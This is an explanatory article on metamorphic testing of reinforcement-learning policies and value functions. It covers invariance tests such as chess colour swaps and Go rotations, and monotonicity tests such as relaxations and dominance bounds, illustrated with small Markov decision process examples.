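# Invariance and monotonicity tests of learned policies and value functions

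## Why related inputs are compared when the right answer is unknown

Invariance and monotonicity tests can find errors in automated decision systems when nobody has the correct answers. A tester gives the system two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs would have to be. An invariance test requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter, as when the two players in a chess position swap colours. A monotonicity test requires that the output never move the wrong way when the input becomes better, easier or larger in a stated respect. For instance, a driver with less traffic ahead should not face a higher risk of crashing. If the outputs break the required relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester may not know which.

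The systems under test learned how to make decisions from data or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They include chess and Go engines, controllers for vehicles and robots, and language models that forecast events or judge cases.

### Policies and values in a small example

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting and collecting rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards along the way. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

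The book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through an example with a column of five cells. An agent in one of the middle three cells (s1, s2 and s3, from top to bottom) can step up or down. The process stops when the agent reaches either end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and no reward otherwise. A discount factor γ of 0.9 reduces the reward for each step of delay.

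A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Always step down" is a policy, and so is "always step up", which never earns anything. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward to expect from following that policy from there on. The optimal value, V*, is the value under the best possible policy. Stepping down is always best in this column, so V*(s3) = 1, V*(s2) = 0.9 and V*(s1) = 0.81. These numbers satisfy Bellman's optimality equation:

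V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states to which the action may lead. From s2, stepping down gives no immediate reward and leads to s3, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stepping up leads to s1, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The optimal values are the equation's only solution, so a reader can check a proposed answer by hand.

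A learned value function, v, is an estimate of such values, usually the output of a neural network. If a network trained on the column returned v(s2) = 0.62, a tester would know that it was 0.28 too low. In principle, the same check works for any finite problem. Value iteration, the textbook method, applies Bellman's equation to every state repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps cut it to a tenth. But every sweep has to visit every state, and the number of states multiplies with each additional chess piece or car, so nobody has V* for the problems people care about.

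### How an engine combines a network with search

Game engines contain both a policy and a value function. Many later engines are modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy is a list of move probabilities, **p**. The value function's output is a number, v, that estimates the expected result on a scale where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

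The engine looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the move its network rates likeliest. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens the network's move probabilities to a "first glance" at the board. AlphaZero's search method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. Each step of a simulation favours moves with a high network probability, few visits so far and a good average value across the positions they have led to. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value is added to the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the engine plays the move it has visited most. Because the network makes the search so selective, AlphaZero needed to search only about 80,000 chess positions a second to beat Stockfish, a conventional engine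 that searched 70 million.

Training pushes v towards the final result of each game the program plays against itself, and **p** towards the search's distribution of visits. The target for v therefore matches V* only to the extent that the program plays perfectly.

Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* describes the same combination of network and tree search in an open-source engine that testers have studied closely. Which output a tester examines matters for any engine of this kind, because search is meant to correct poor initial estimates, and so the raw network value can differ a good deal from the value after several hundred simulations.

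### The missing answer

Suppose an engine gives the value 0.62 to a complicated middlegame position. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so under perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and its true value for the player to move is 1, 0 or −1. The engine's 0.62 is a weighted guess among those results, and nobody can say whether it is a good one. Even for the starting position, as Silver and colleagues note, optimal play is only believed to lead to a draw.

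Chess tablebases, which programs compute backwards from checkmate, give exact answers for all positions with up to seven pieces. Lichess' *Op1* makes public a partial table for eight pieces, which takes up 63 tebibytes. A game begins with 32 pieces, so exact answers are available only near the end. Playing a position out does not help much, because the result reflects every later move by both sides as well as the evaluation being tested.

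The same difficulty arises in control problems. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* that a driving policy is not always at fault when it crashes, because traffic can make a crash unavoidable. They count a situation as a bug only if the policy's probability of failing from there is higher than the lowest probability any policy could achieve. This definition is sensible but unusable on its own, because finding that lowest probability means solving the driving problem first. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* makes the general point that deciding whether a policy errs in a given state is as hard as optimal planning.

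Software engineers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that can tell them apart. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, treat it as a bottleneck for all automated testing, because without an oracle a person has to judge each result. With learned systems, the person often cannot judge it either. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give several reasons besides the difficulty of the task. A forecast cannot be checked until its date arrives. If a court jails a suspect, nobody can find out whether that suspect would have reoffended on bail. On some legal questions, competent people disagree about the right answer.

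### Relations between answers that nobody has

If the discount factor in the earlier column of cells is unknown, the values of s1, s2 and s3 are unknown too. But for any γ between 0 and 1, V* cannot fall as the starting cell moves closer to the reward. If both ends gave a reward of 1, the column would be symmetric, so s1 and s3 would have the same value. A network that broke either rule would be wrong about at least one cell, and we can detect this without solving for V*.

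Fluri and colleagues write the general form as an implication. If some inputs satisfy a relation P, then their correct outputs satisfy a relation Q:

P(x1, x2, …) ⟹ Q(y1, y2, …)

The x are the inputs and the y are the correct outputs, which are unknown but not needed for the test. The tester replaces the y with the system's own outputs and checks whether Q holds. Both relations must be simple enough for a human to verify. Software engineers call a rule of this form a metamorphic relation.

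For an invariance, let x1 be a chess position and let x2 be the same position with the colours exchanged, so that White and Black swap arrangements and the turn passes to the other colour. P is the condition that x2 is the colour-swapped x1, and Q is the condition that y1 = y2, with both values taken from the viewpoint of the player to move. Suppose an engine returns 0.62 for x1 and 0.20 for x2. Both positions have the same true value, so at least one of these numbers is off by 0.21 or more, half the difference between them, but the comparison doesn't show which.

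Fluri and colleagues illustrate monotonicity with a football tournament. A team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of winning cannot exceed its chance of surviving. If a forecasting model assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament, it must also assign at least a 50% chance of Argentina surviving the group stage. If it assigns only 40%, a tester can tell before the first match that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

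The same reasoning can show that a crash was avoidable, even if the tester doesn't know the best way to drive in either of the scenes being compared. Eniser and colleagues compare a highway scene with an easier version that has less traffic. Provided the remaining cars behave as before, the manoeuvres that avoid a collision in the full scene also avoid one in the easier scene. So if a policy drives safely through the heavy traffic but crashes in the light traffic, it could have avoided the crash.

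Some relations are more certain than others. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing policies. In its running example, a spacecraft landing, the agent should use more thrust if the tester doubles the gravity. That is a reasonable expectation of competent flying, but it does not follow from the definition of the task, so a policy that violates it should be examined more closely before anyone reports an error. A relation is *sound* if the correct outputs always satisfy it, as with the rule that a team must survive the group stage to win the cup. Fluri and colleagues mostly use sound relations and accept that they may find fewer errors as a result.

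### From shortest paths to superhuman systems

The idea began in software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers studied the runs that exposed an error and usually set aside the ones that looked fine. They proposed using each apparently successful run to create the next test, on the assumption that the program still contained a bug. The name refers to how new test cases evolve out of old ones.

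Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a returned distance is the shortest, but the tester can swap the start and destination and check that the distance stays the same. The tester can also pick a point on the returned route and run the program from the start to that point, then from that point to the destination. The two distances must add up to the original. Chen and colleagues planted a faulty update step in such a program and showed that these follow-up queries expose it.

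In another of their examples, comparing two runs exposes a bug even though the first answer is correct. A program with a faulty initialization solves three linear equations in three unknowns and returns (0, 0, 1/3), which substitution confirms. The tester then exchanges the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, and the program reports that no solution exists. Checking only the first answer against an answer key would have missed the bug.

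The method also suits machine learning. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example that it is hardly possible to fully define what a cat looks like, but a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. Early relations for driving systems were rules about single outputs, such as slowing down by 25% in rain, so someone had to know the right adjustment in advance. Eniser and colleagues removed that requirement by comparing whole runs of a policy from two starting states, so the tester only needs to know which state is easier.

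Fluri and colleagues extended this approach to systems stronger than the people testing them. In most earlier machine learning work, the correct answers existed but were expensive to collect. For a superhuman chess engine, there may be no person or better program that can supply them. The colour-swap test needs neither, because any amateur can see that a position and its colour-swapped version are equivalent. The test found disagreements between Leela Chess Zero's outputs for such pairs.

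More recent work has applied the method to software agents and robots. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that use software tools. Two descriptions of the same task should lead to the same final state, such as the same meeting being booked, even if the agent words its replies or orders its steps differently. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) covers robots whose models turn camera images and verbal instructions into movement. The study also had a partial oracle, an automatic check of whether the robot had reached its goal. In a classification built from 192 annotated failures, comparisons of related runs caught problems with motion quality and handling that the goal check largely missed, while the goal check remained good at catching unfinished tasks. Comparing related runs can therefore be useful even when some of the right answers are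 known.

### Accuracy benchmarks and noise tests

An accuracy benchmark compares each output with a stored answer, so it can't be used when the right answer is unknown. It also measures something different from a test that compares related inputs. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the World Cup test but is useless. Gross and colleagues therefore describe metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient conditions for correctness. A system with a strong overall record can still make bad individual judgements. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish in 2017, which is excellent evidence about its overall play but little evidence that its value for any particular position was right.

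Robustness tests are more similar to invariance tests, and people confuse the two more easily. In a typical robustness test, the tester adds noise to the input and checks whether the behaviour changes. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that fires its thrusters late and crashes because its sensors report too great an altitude. This is a real weakness, but firing late may have been the right response to the altitude reported. In the highway and chess comparisons, each input accurately describes its own situation, so false input cannot explain a failure.

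The size of a change to the input is also a poor guide to how much the output should change. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one, so a test that required stable outputs under small changes would penalize an engine for evaluating both positions correctly. Swapping the colours alters almost every occupied square but doesn't change the correct value. A noise test is an invariance test only when the tester has a reason, based on the problem itself, to think that the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged.

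## Invariance: changes that should not affect a decision

The most secure basis for an invariance test is a symmetry of the decision process, a renaming of states and actions that leaves every reward and transition probability unchanged. If such a renaming exists, a short proof shows that each state has the same optimal value as its renamed counterpart.

### Renaming states and actions

With a reward of 1 at both ends, the five-cell column from before can be turned upside down, which swaps s1 and s3 and leaves s2 in place. The actions "up" and "down" must also swap, because stepping up from s1 corresponds to stepping down from s3, and both earn the reward. A tester who flipped the cells but not the actions would compare stepping up from s1, which earns 1, with stepping up from s3, which earns nothing.

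Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact definition. Write gs for the state that the renaming g assigns to s, and ga for the action that it assigns to a. The renaming must be one-to-one, so that it can also run backwards. It is a symmetry if, for all s, a and s′,

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Matching actions must earn the same reward and lead to matching states with the same probability. With a reward only at the bottom, turning the column over satisfies the second condition but not the first, and the optimal values of s1 and s3 do differ (0.81 and 1).

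The available actions often depend on the state, so *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines symmetries on admissible state-action pairs. In a board game, g must turn every legal move in s into a legal move in gs, with no legal move in gs left over.

Sometimes a transformation changes only part of an action. Wang and colleagues study a robot arm whose state is a depth image centred on the gripper. Rotating the image by 90° also rotates the direction in which the gripper should move across the table, but the commands that raise, open or twist the gripper stay the same. The laws of motion do not depend on the viewing direction, so the transition condition holds. The task's designer has to make sure the reward condition also holds.

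When a test rotates the image, the robot should rotate its movement to match. A tester can easily forget this and penalize the robot for moving correctly. In *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026) point out that methods that add altered images to a training set often make the same mistake, transforming the states without relabelling the actions.

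### Why the optimal values match

The proof needs only Bellman's optimality equation. For the renamed state gs, the equation is

V*(gs) = max over b of [ R(gs, b) + γ · Σₜ T(gs, b, t) V*(t) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states t. Because g is one-to-one, each action b in gs is ga for exactly one action a in s, and each state t is gs′ for exactly one s′. Substituting these names reorders the terms but changes neither the maximum nor the sum:

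V*(gs) = max over a of [ R(gs, ga) + γ · Σₛ′ T(gs, ga, gs′) V*(gs′) ]

The two symmetry conditions now remove g from the reward and the probability:

V*(gs) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(gs′) ]

If we write W(s) = V*(gs), the last line is Bellman's equation for the original process, with W in place of V*. That equation has only one solution, so W = V*, which means V*(gs) = V*(s) for every state s.

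The discount factor γ ensures that the Bellman equation has only one solution. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its size. If both candidates solved the equation, the update would leave them unchanged, so their largest difference d would satisfy d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0, so the two solutions are the same.

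Chess and Go have no discount, so this last step fails for them, and we use induction instead. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) proves a similar result by starting from the immediate reward and adding one step at a time. In a board game, we can start from finished games, whose results match by assumption. Suppose the values match for every position from which the game must end within n moves. Then they also match for n + 1 moves, because matching moves lead to matching positions, whichever player is choosing. The induction reaches every position as long as the rules force every game to end.

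Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards, which is the quantity inside the brackets of Bellman's equation. The same argument gives Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a), so a is a best action in s exactly when ga is a best action in gs. Optimal values are invariant, while optimal policies are equivariant, meaning that when g transforms the state, it also transforms the best action. If several actions tie for best, g maps the whole set of best actions in s to the set of best actions in gs, and a policy may choose actions that don't correspond under g from the two sets without making an error.

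### Which changes to a chessboard are symmetries

Chess moves are deterministic, and for deterministic processes *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler transition condition: if action a leads from state s to s′, then ga must lead from gs to gs′. A change to the board therefore qualifies if the legal moves match one for one, now and at every later turn, and the final results match.

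| Change to the position | Exact when | What must change with the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Colour swap, with the ranks reversed | Always | Side to move, castling rights, en passant square, earlier positions |
| Left-right mirror | No castling rights remain | En passant square, earlier positions |
| Any other rotation or reflection | There are no pawns and no castling rights | Earlier positions |

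Earlier positions matter because a game can be drawn by repetition. The en passant square is the square a pawn has just skipped by advancing two squares. An enemy pawn may capture that pawn by moving to the skipped square.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* describes the colour swap, in which a white pawn on c2 becomes a black pawn on c7 and an en passant square on the third rank moves to the sixth. Reversing the ranks is necessary because a black pawn left on c2 would be one step from promotion. Rotating the board by 180° and changing the pieces' colours is a different operation, because it also exchanges left and right. The white king on e1 then becomes a black king on d8 instead of e8, which matters if Black can still castle.

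The colour swap leaves the value unchanged if it is measured from the viewpoint of the player to move, but reverses its sign if it is always measured from White's. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* against mixing the two conventions, because doing so would make a perfect evaluator appear to fail.

Rotations and reflections apply to fewer positions. As Fluri and colleagues explain, the board's orientation matters only because pawns move in one direction and castling requires a king and rook on their original squares. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change how the other pieces move. A left-right reflection also preserves the pawns' direction, so it is valid with pawns on the board once neither player can castle.

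Engine programmers have long used these rules to find bugs. In *Position flipping*, a developer called michiguel describes flipping the position every time the evaluation function runs in debugging mode, and also mirroring it left to right, but only if no castling is available. Tom Likens recommends the same restriction in *Debugging a Chess Engine's Move Generator*.

### The castling mistake

Song and colleagues tested six language models on chess positions without applying this restriction. Their procedure mirrors the files, so a becomes h and b becomes g, and swaps each player's kingside and queenside castling rights in the notation. They reason that this preserves all the position's strategic and tactical features, but the procedure changes which moves are legal.

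*Castling Rules in Chess Variants* lists the squares involved. White's king starts on e1. Castling short takes it to g1 and brings the rook from h1 to f1, while castling long takes it to c1 and brings the rook from a1 to d1. Mirroring the board puts the king on d1, where standard rules do not allow castling, so the exchanged rights refer to moves that do not exist. The mirror image of castling short would take the king from d1 to b1 and the rook from a1 to c1.

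Using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces and allows castling from other squares, does not fix the test. A Lichess forum discussion, *Playing with wrong placement of the Queen*, notes that castling short under these rules always leaves the king on g1 and the rook on f1. Castling long always leaves them on c1 and d1, each one file away from where mirrored short castling would put them.

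The procedure also leaves the en passant square unchanged. If White has just advanced a pawn to e4, the en passant square is e3. The mirror moves the pawn to d4, so the en passant square should move to d3. Song and colleagues' description of the colour swap also keeps the en passant square unchanged, although its rank should change.

Song and colleagues checked one position and its mirror image with the engine Stockfish, which gave both the same score. This suggests that the right to castle made little difference in that position. But if White must castle to escape an attack, White has no escape in the mirror image, and a model that scored the two positions very differently could be right about both. Different scores for mirrored positions are therefore not proof of error when castling rights remain, though this objection does not apply once those rights are gone.

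### Go

The rules of Go are the same in every direction. Players place stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and captures depend only on which intersections are adjacent. The square board has eight symmetries: four rotations, including rotation by 0°, and four reflections. None of them changes the value of a position.

A Go policy assigns a probability to each of the 361 intersections and to passing. When the tester rotates the board, the 361 probabilities must be rotated with it, while the probability of passing stays where it is. On an empty board, the tester can check move values with a single query. Rotating an empty board leaves the position unchanged but moves each corner to another corner, so the four corner points must all have the same value as first moves.

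The state of a Go game includes more than the stones on the board. The ko rule forbids a player from recapturing a stone at once if that would restore the previous position, and some versions of the rules forbid the return of any earlier position. Two identical arrangements of stones can therefore allow different moves. If an engine's input includes recent positions, the tester must rotate all of them the same way and leave the side to move unchanged. Rotating only the latest position would describe a game that could not have happened.

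Swapping the colours is always valid in chess but needs a correction in Go. White usually receives 6.5 or 7.5 points as compensation for moving second. After a colour swap, those points must go to Black, or the swap can change who is winning.

### Before and after a move

Other invariance tests compare two moments in the same game. If a player has only one legal move, making that move cannot change who should win. The reason is again Bellman's equation, which loses its maximum when there is only one action:

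V*(s) = R(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′)

The two values are equal only after corrections for reward, discounting and chance. In the original column, with one reward at the bottom, the best move from s2 raises the value from 0.9 to 1 because the reward is one step closer. The next move lowers it from 1 to 0 because the agent has collected the reward and the process has ended. A test for plain equality would report both changes as errors, even though the value function is perfect. If the next state depends on a dice roll, the equation constrains only the average over all rolls, so one lucky roll can raise the value a lot without any error.

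Chess needs only one correction, a change of sign. It has no chance, no discount and no reward before the end, but the turn passes to the opponent, so a forced move from s to s′ gives V*(s) = −V*(s′) when each value takes the viewpoint of the player to move. Leela Chess Zero scores positions this way, so Fluri and colleagues check that its evaluations before and after a forced move are exact negatives. For example, an evaluation of 0.62 before the move should become −0.62 after it. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, compares scores that always take White's viewpoint, and these should stay the same after a forced move.

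Positions with a single legal move are unusual, so Fluri and colleagues also compare the engine's evaluations before and after its recommended move. For any legal move, V*(s) ≥ −V*(s′), with equality only if the move is optimal. A drop in the player's prospects therefore does not show that either value is wrong, because the engine may have recommended a bad move. For example, it could correctly evaluate a position as a draw, recommend a losing move, and then correctly evaluate the new position as lost. But if the player's prospects appear to improve after the move, at least one value must be wrong, because no move can achieve more than the optimal value.

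Small changes in evaluation after a recommended move are unavoidable for an engine that expresses uncertainty. An evaluation of 0.62 has to reach 1, 0 or −1 by the end of the game. If the player wins 40 half-moves later (a half-move is one player's turn), the evaluation must rise by 0.38, or about 0.01 per half-move. Fluri and colleagues estimate this drift at around 1/N when N half-moves remain, and they do not count such small discrepancies as failures. This reasoning does not justify a change after a forced move, because the position before it has only one continuation.

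### Irrelevant features

Some features of a state are irrelevant to the decision, even though changing them is not a symmetry. Suppose a lamp hangs beside the column of cells. At each step, a red lamp turns green with probability 0.9 and a green lamp turns red with probability 0.1. Swapping the colours is not a symmetry, because the two probabilities differ. But the lamp affects neither the agent's movement nor its reward, so V* cannot depend on it.

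The general tool for such cases is an MDP homomorphism, a map that merges states of a Markov decision process to produce a smaller one. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) specifies that merged state-action pairs must earn the same reward and have the same total probability of leading into each merged group of states. Merging the red-lamp and green-lamp versions of each cell satisfies both conditions and gives back the original column. According to *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), all merged pairs have the same optimal value. A symmetry is the special case in which the merged states are renamed versions of each other.

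A feature that causes nothing can still matter to a decision if it carries information about something relevant that the agent cannot see. Suppose something sometimes blocks the bottom exit, the agent cannot see it, and the lamp tends to be red when the exit is blocked. The lamp has no influence on the agent's movement, but a good policy should respond to it because it is evidence about which way to go. So before requiring a policy to ignore a feature, the tester has to check that the feature carries no such information.

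### Rewording

A test that rewords a question for a language model is sound only if the two versions mean the same thing. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, one question is whether Cavendish bananas' share of global exports will fall below 50% by 2035, and the other is whether their share of worldwide banana exports will fall below 50% before 2035. Most readers would treat these as the same question, but taken literally, the first could refer to exports of all goods, and "by 2035" might include that year. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and acknowledge that they may have missed some unsound ones.

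Formal notation removes much of the ambiguity. Song and colleagues compare evaluations of chess positions across several formats. FEN is a line of text that records the pieces, the side to move, castling rights, any en passant square and the move counters. PGN lists all the moves of a game. Both can specify the same board exactly, but only PGN shows whether a position has occurred before. A third format, a prose summary, might mention active pieces and an exposed king without naming every square. Many positions fit such a summary, so a model that scores it differently from the FEN may be responding sensibly to missing information.

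### When a symmetry is only approximate

Outside board games, exact symmetries are uncommon. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal in a space with an obstacle. Rotating the agent and the goal by 90° usually rotates the best action too, but in some places the rotated action runs into the obstacle. This happens because the state records only the agent and the goal. If the tester could rotate the obstacle as well, the symmetry would be exact. In real robots, motor limits and blocked camera views also break symmetries, and these are harder to rotate.

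Chang and colleagues calculate how much such mismatches can matter. They construct a symmetric version of the process by averaging rewards and transition probabilities over all the renamings. For each state and action, let ε_R be the difference between the true and the averaged reward. Let ε_P be the difference between the true and the averaged transition probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting error in one step of Bellman's equation is at most

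δ = ε_R + 2γ · V_max · ε_P

where V_max is the largest value that the rewards allow. If δ now stands for the largest such error anywhere in the process, the optimal values of the true and averaged processes differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). A local mismatch can therefore affect values far away, because the agent may later pass through the place where the symmetry fails.

This result also gives a tolerance for testing. In the averaged process, matching states have equal values. Each true value lies within δ/(1 − γ) of that shared value, so the true values of two matching states can differ by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). If a value function gives them values further apart than this, it is wrong about at least one of them.

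The tolerance can be very loose. Suppose the reward is 1 at the bottom of the column and 0.98 at the top, with γ = 0.9. The averaged reward is 0.99, so δ is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.2. The true optimal values of s3 and s1 are 1 and 0.98, which differ by only 0.02, so a network could be wrong by several times that difference and still pass. With γ = 0.99, the tolerance would be 2, more than any value in the column, and the test could not detect any error between 0 and 1.

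## Monotonicity: changes that should push a decision one way

A symmetry pairs states that are equally good. Testers can compare many more states if they also use pairs in which one state is better, such as the same road with and without a particular car on it. They then need a proof that the state they expect to be better has the higher optimal value, because such intuitions often have exceptions.

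### Copying a plan

In a simple game, a player holds some coins and may bet one coin on a single fair coin toss. The player then receives a prize of 10 for having at least 2 coins, or 20 for having at least 4. An extra coin cannot hurt, because a player with 3 coins can do whatever a player with 2 would do and finish one coin ahead whichever way the toss goes. The prize never falls as the number of coins rises, so the player with 3 coins receives at least as much.

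The argument applies to any states s and t for which every plan that works in s can be copied in t with at least as good a result. The best plan in s is worth V*(s), so its copy in t is worth at least V*(s). The best plan in t is worth at least as much as the copy. Therefore

V*(t) ≥ value of the copied plan in t ≥ V*(s)

An ordering based on copying plans usually leaves some pairs of states unranked. If one road has fewer cars and the other has a later deadline, each may allow a plan that fails on the other, and the pair then can't be used to test monotonicity.

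Checking every plan is impractical, so planning researchers check one step at a time. In a simulation relation between states s and t, each move from s to a state s′ has a matching move from t to a state t′, and s′ and t′ must also satisfy the relation. *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning*, by Torralba, also requires t to be a goal state whenever s is one, and the matching move to cost no more than the original. Because the condition applies again after every move, it covers plans of any length.

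When states are numbers, as with coins, Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, gives three conditions under which V* rises with the state, or at least never falls. A higher state must offer every action that a lower one does. Each action's reward must not fall as the state rises. And starting higher must not reduce the chance that an action leads to a state above any given threshold. (Light also requires some continuity conditions, which finite problems meet automatically.)

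Value iteration shows why these conditions suffice. It can start with an estimate of 0 for every state, which never falls as the state rises. If one estimate has this property, so does the next, because a higher state has the same actions available, with rewards and average next values at least as large. The estimates converge to V*, so V* has the property too.

### Relaxations

Eniser and colleagues use the copying argument for policies that have to avoid a failure such as a crash. They say that t relaxes s if, for every policy in s, there is a policy in t that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same random seed. A seed is a number that fixes the random events in a simulation. The second policy must therefore succeed in every set of random events that the first one survives, not just equally often on average.

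Their examples of relaxations are removing obstacles, adding resources and postponing deadlines. Whether each is sound depends on the environment. Removing a car is sound in their highway game because the other cars drive at constant speed and never change lanes, so they move as before. If another driver could accelerate into the gap, the original manoeuvres might cause a crash.

Extra fuel is harmless if the simulator treats fuel only as a limit on how long the engine can run. But if fuel has weight, the same engine burn slows the heavier craft less, and repeating the actions that landed the lighter craft could crash the heavier one. A later deadline is harmless if finishing early still counts as success and nothing else in the environment depends on the deadline.

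After some relaxations, repeating the original actions is not enough to succeed. In a moon-landing game, Eniser and colleagues lower the ground to give the lander more time. A lander that repeated its old descent would reach the old ground level and still have some way to fall. A good policy could probably complete the landing, but the engines' force is partly random, so showing that the longer descent succeeds whenever the shorter one does requires a further argument.

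In environments without chance, the definition is very permissive. Any two states from which success is possible relax each other, so a crowded road that a perfect driver could just get through counts as a relaxation of an empty one. This is enough to show that a failure was avoidable, but it does not measure how much easier one state is than another.

### Putting a number on "easier"

Dominance functions provide such a measure for planning problems in which actions have costs, chance plays no part and the aim is to reach a goal as cheaply as possible. Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from s. A dominance function D(s, t) is a proven lower bound on how much cheaper t is to solve than s:

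D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

If we treat costs as negative rewards and do not discount them, V* is −h*, and the inequality becomes V*(t) ≥ V*(s) + D(s, t). If D is positive, h*(t) is lower than h*(s) by at least D. If D is 0, h*(t) is no higher than h*(s), and if D is −2, it is at most 2 higher. If D is −∞, there is no bound.

Torralba illustrates this with a truck that must take a package from A to B. The table compares Torralba's bounds with the true savings when driving, loading and unloading each cost 1.

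| State s | State t | D(s, t) | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at A, package at A | Truck at A, package loaded | 1 | 1 |
| Truck at A, package at A | Truck at B, package at A | −1 | −1 |
| Truck at B, package at A | Truck at A, package loaded | 0 | 2 |
| Truck at A, package at A | Truck at A, package delivered | 2 | 3 |

The bound can be loose because the method scores the truck and the package separately and adds the results. In the third row, it gives 1 for loading the package and −1 for the truck's different position, even though the truck was needed at A. Scoring the parts separately keeps the computation manageable. For each part, the algorithm starts from the largest possible values and lowers them until every move from s has a matching response from t within the stated limit. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* runs this calculation once for each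 planning task and can then look up D for any pair of states.

Negative values of D let a tester compare s with a harder state t. Suppose t is s with an added obstacle, and a detour of cost 2 always gets round it, so that D(s, t) = −2. If a policy reaches the goal from s at a cost of 10, an optimal plan from t costs at most 12. A policy that reaches the goal from t at a cost of 13 is therefore at least 1 above the optimum. A relaxation test could not have found this error, because t is not a relaxation of s.

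### Why the best action can switch back and forth

All the relations so far compare values, costs or success. In the betting game, more coins are better, but the best action does not change in one direction as the number of coins grows.

| Coins | Hold | Bet | Optimal value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Bet |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Hold |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 15 | Bet |

With 1 coin, the player has no prize to lose and an even chance of winning 10. With 2 coins, losing a bet forfeits the prize of 10 and winning gains nothing, because 3 coins earn the same prize as 2. With 3 coins, the player keeps the 10 even after losing and has an even chance of 20. The optimal value rises by 5 per coin, but the best action changes from bet to hold and back to bet. A tester who expected richer players to bet at least as readily as poorer ones would report an error in an optimal policy.

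A monotone policy requires an additional condition called increasing differences. Rank the actions from low to high, and recall that Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. For any states x < y and actions a < b, the condition is

Q*(y, b) − Q*(y, a) ≥ Q*(x, b) − Q*(x, a)

The advantage of the higher action must not shrink as the state rises. The mathematician Donald Topkis proved that, under this condition, some optimal policy never switches to a lower action as the state rises. With two actions, if the higher action b is better than a in state x, its advantage is at least as large in the higher state y, so b is still better there. In the betting game, the advantage of betting over holding is 5, −5 and 5 at 1, 2 and 3 coins. Ranking "hold" above "bet" reverses the signs, so the condition fails whichever action is ranked higher.

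*Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) lists the textbook conditions that guarantee increasing differences. They include conditions like Light's for a monotone value, and they also require increasing differences in both the immediate rewards and the chance that the next state exceeds any given threshold. The betting game fails the condition on the next state, because betting raises the chance of finishing with at least 2 coins by one half if the player has 1 coin, lowers it by one half with 2 coins, and leaves it unchanged with 3.

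Krishnamurthy considers these conditions too restrictive for many applications and replaces increasing differences with a weaker condition, a form of interval dominance. With two actions, this condition lets the higher action's advantage shrink as the state rises, but not disappear. The betting game fails this condition too, because the advantage of betting disappears at 2 coins.

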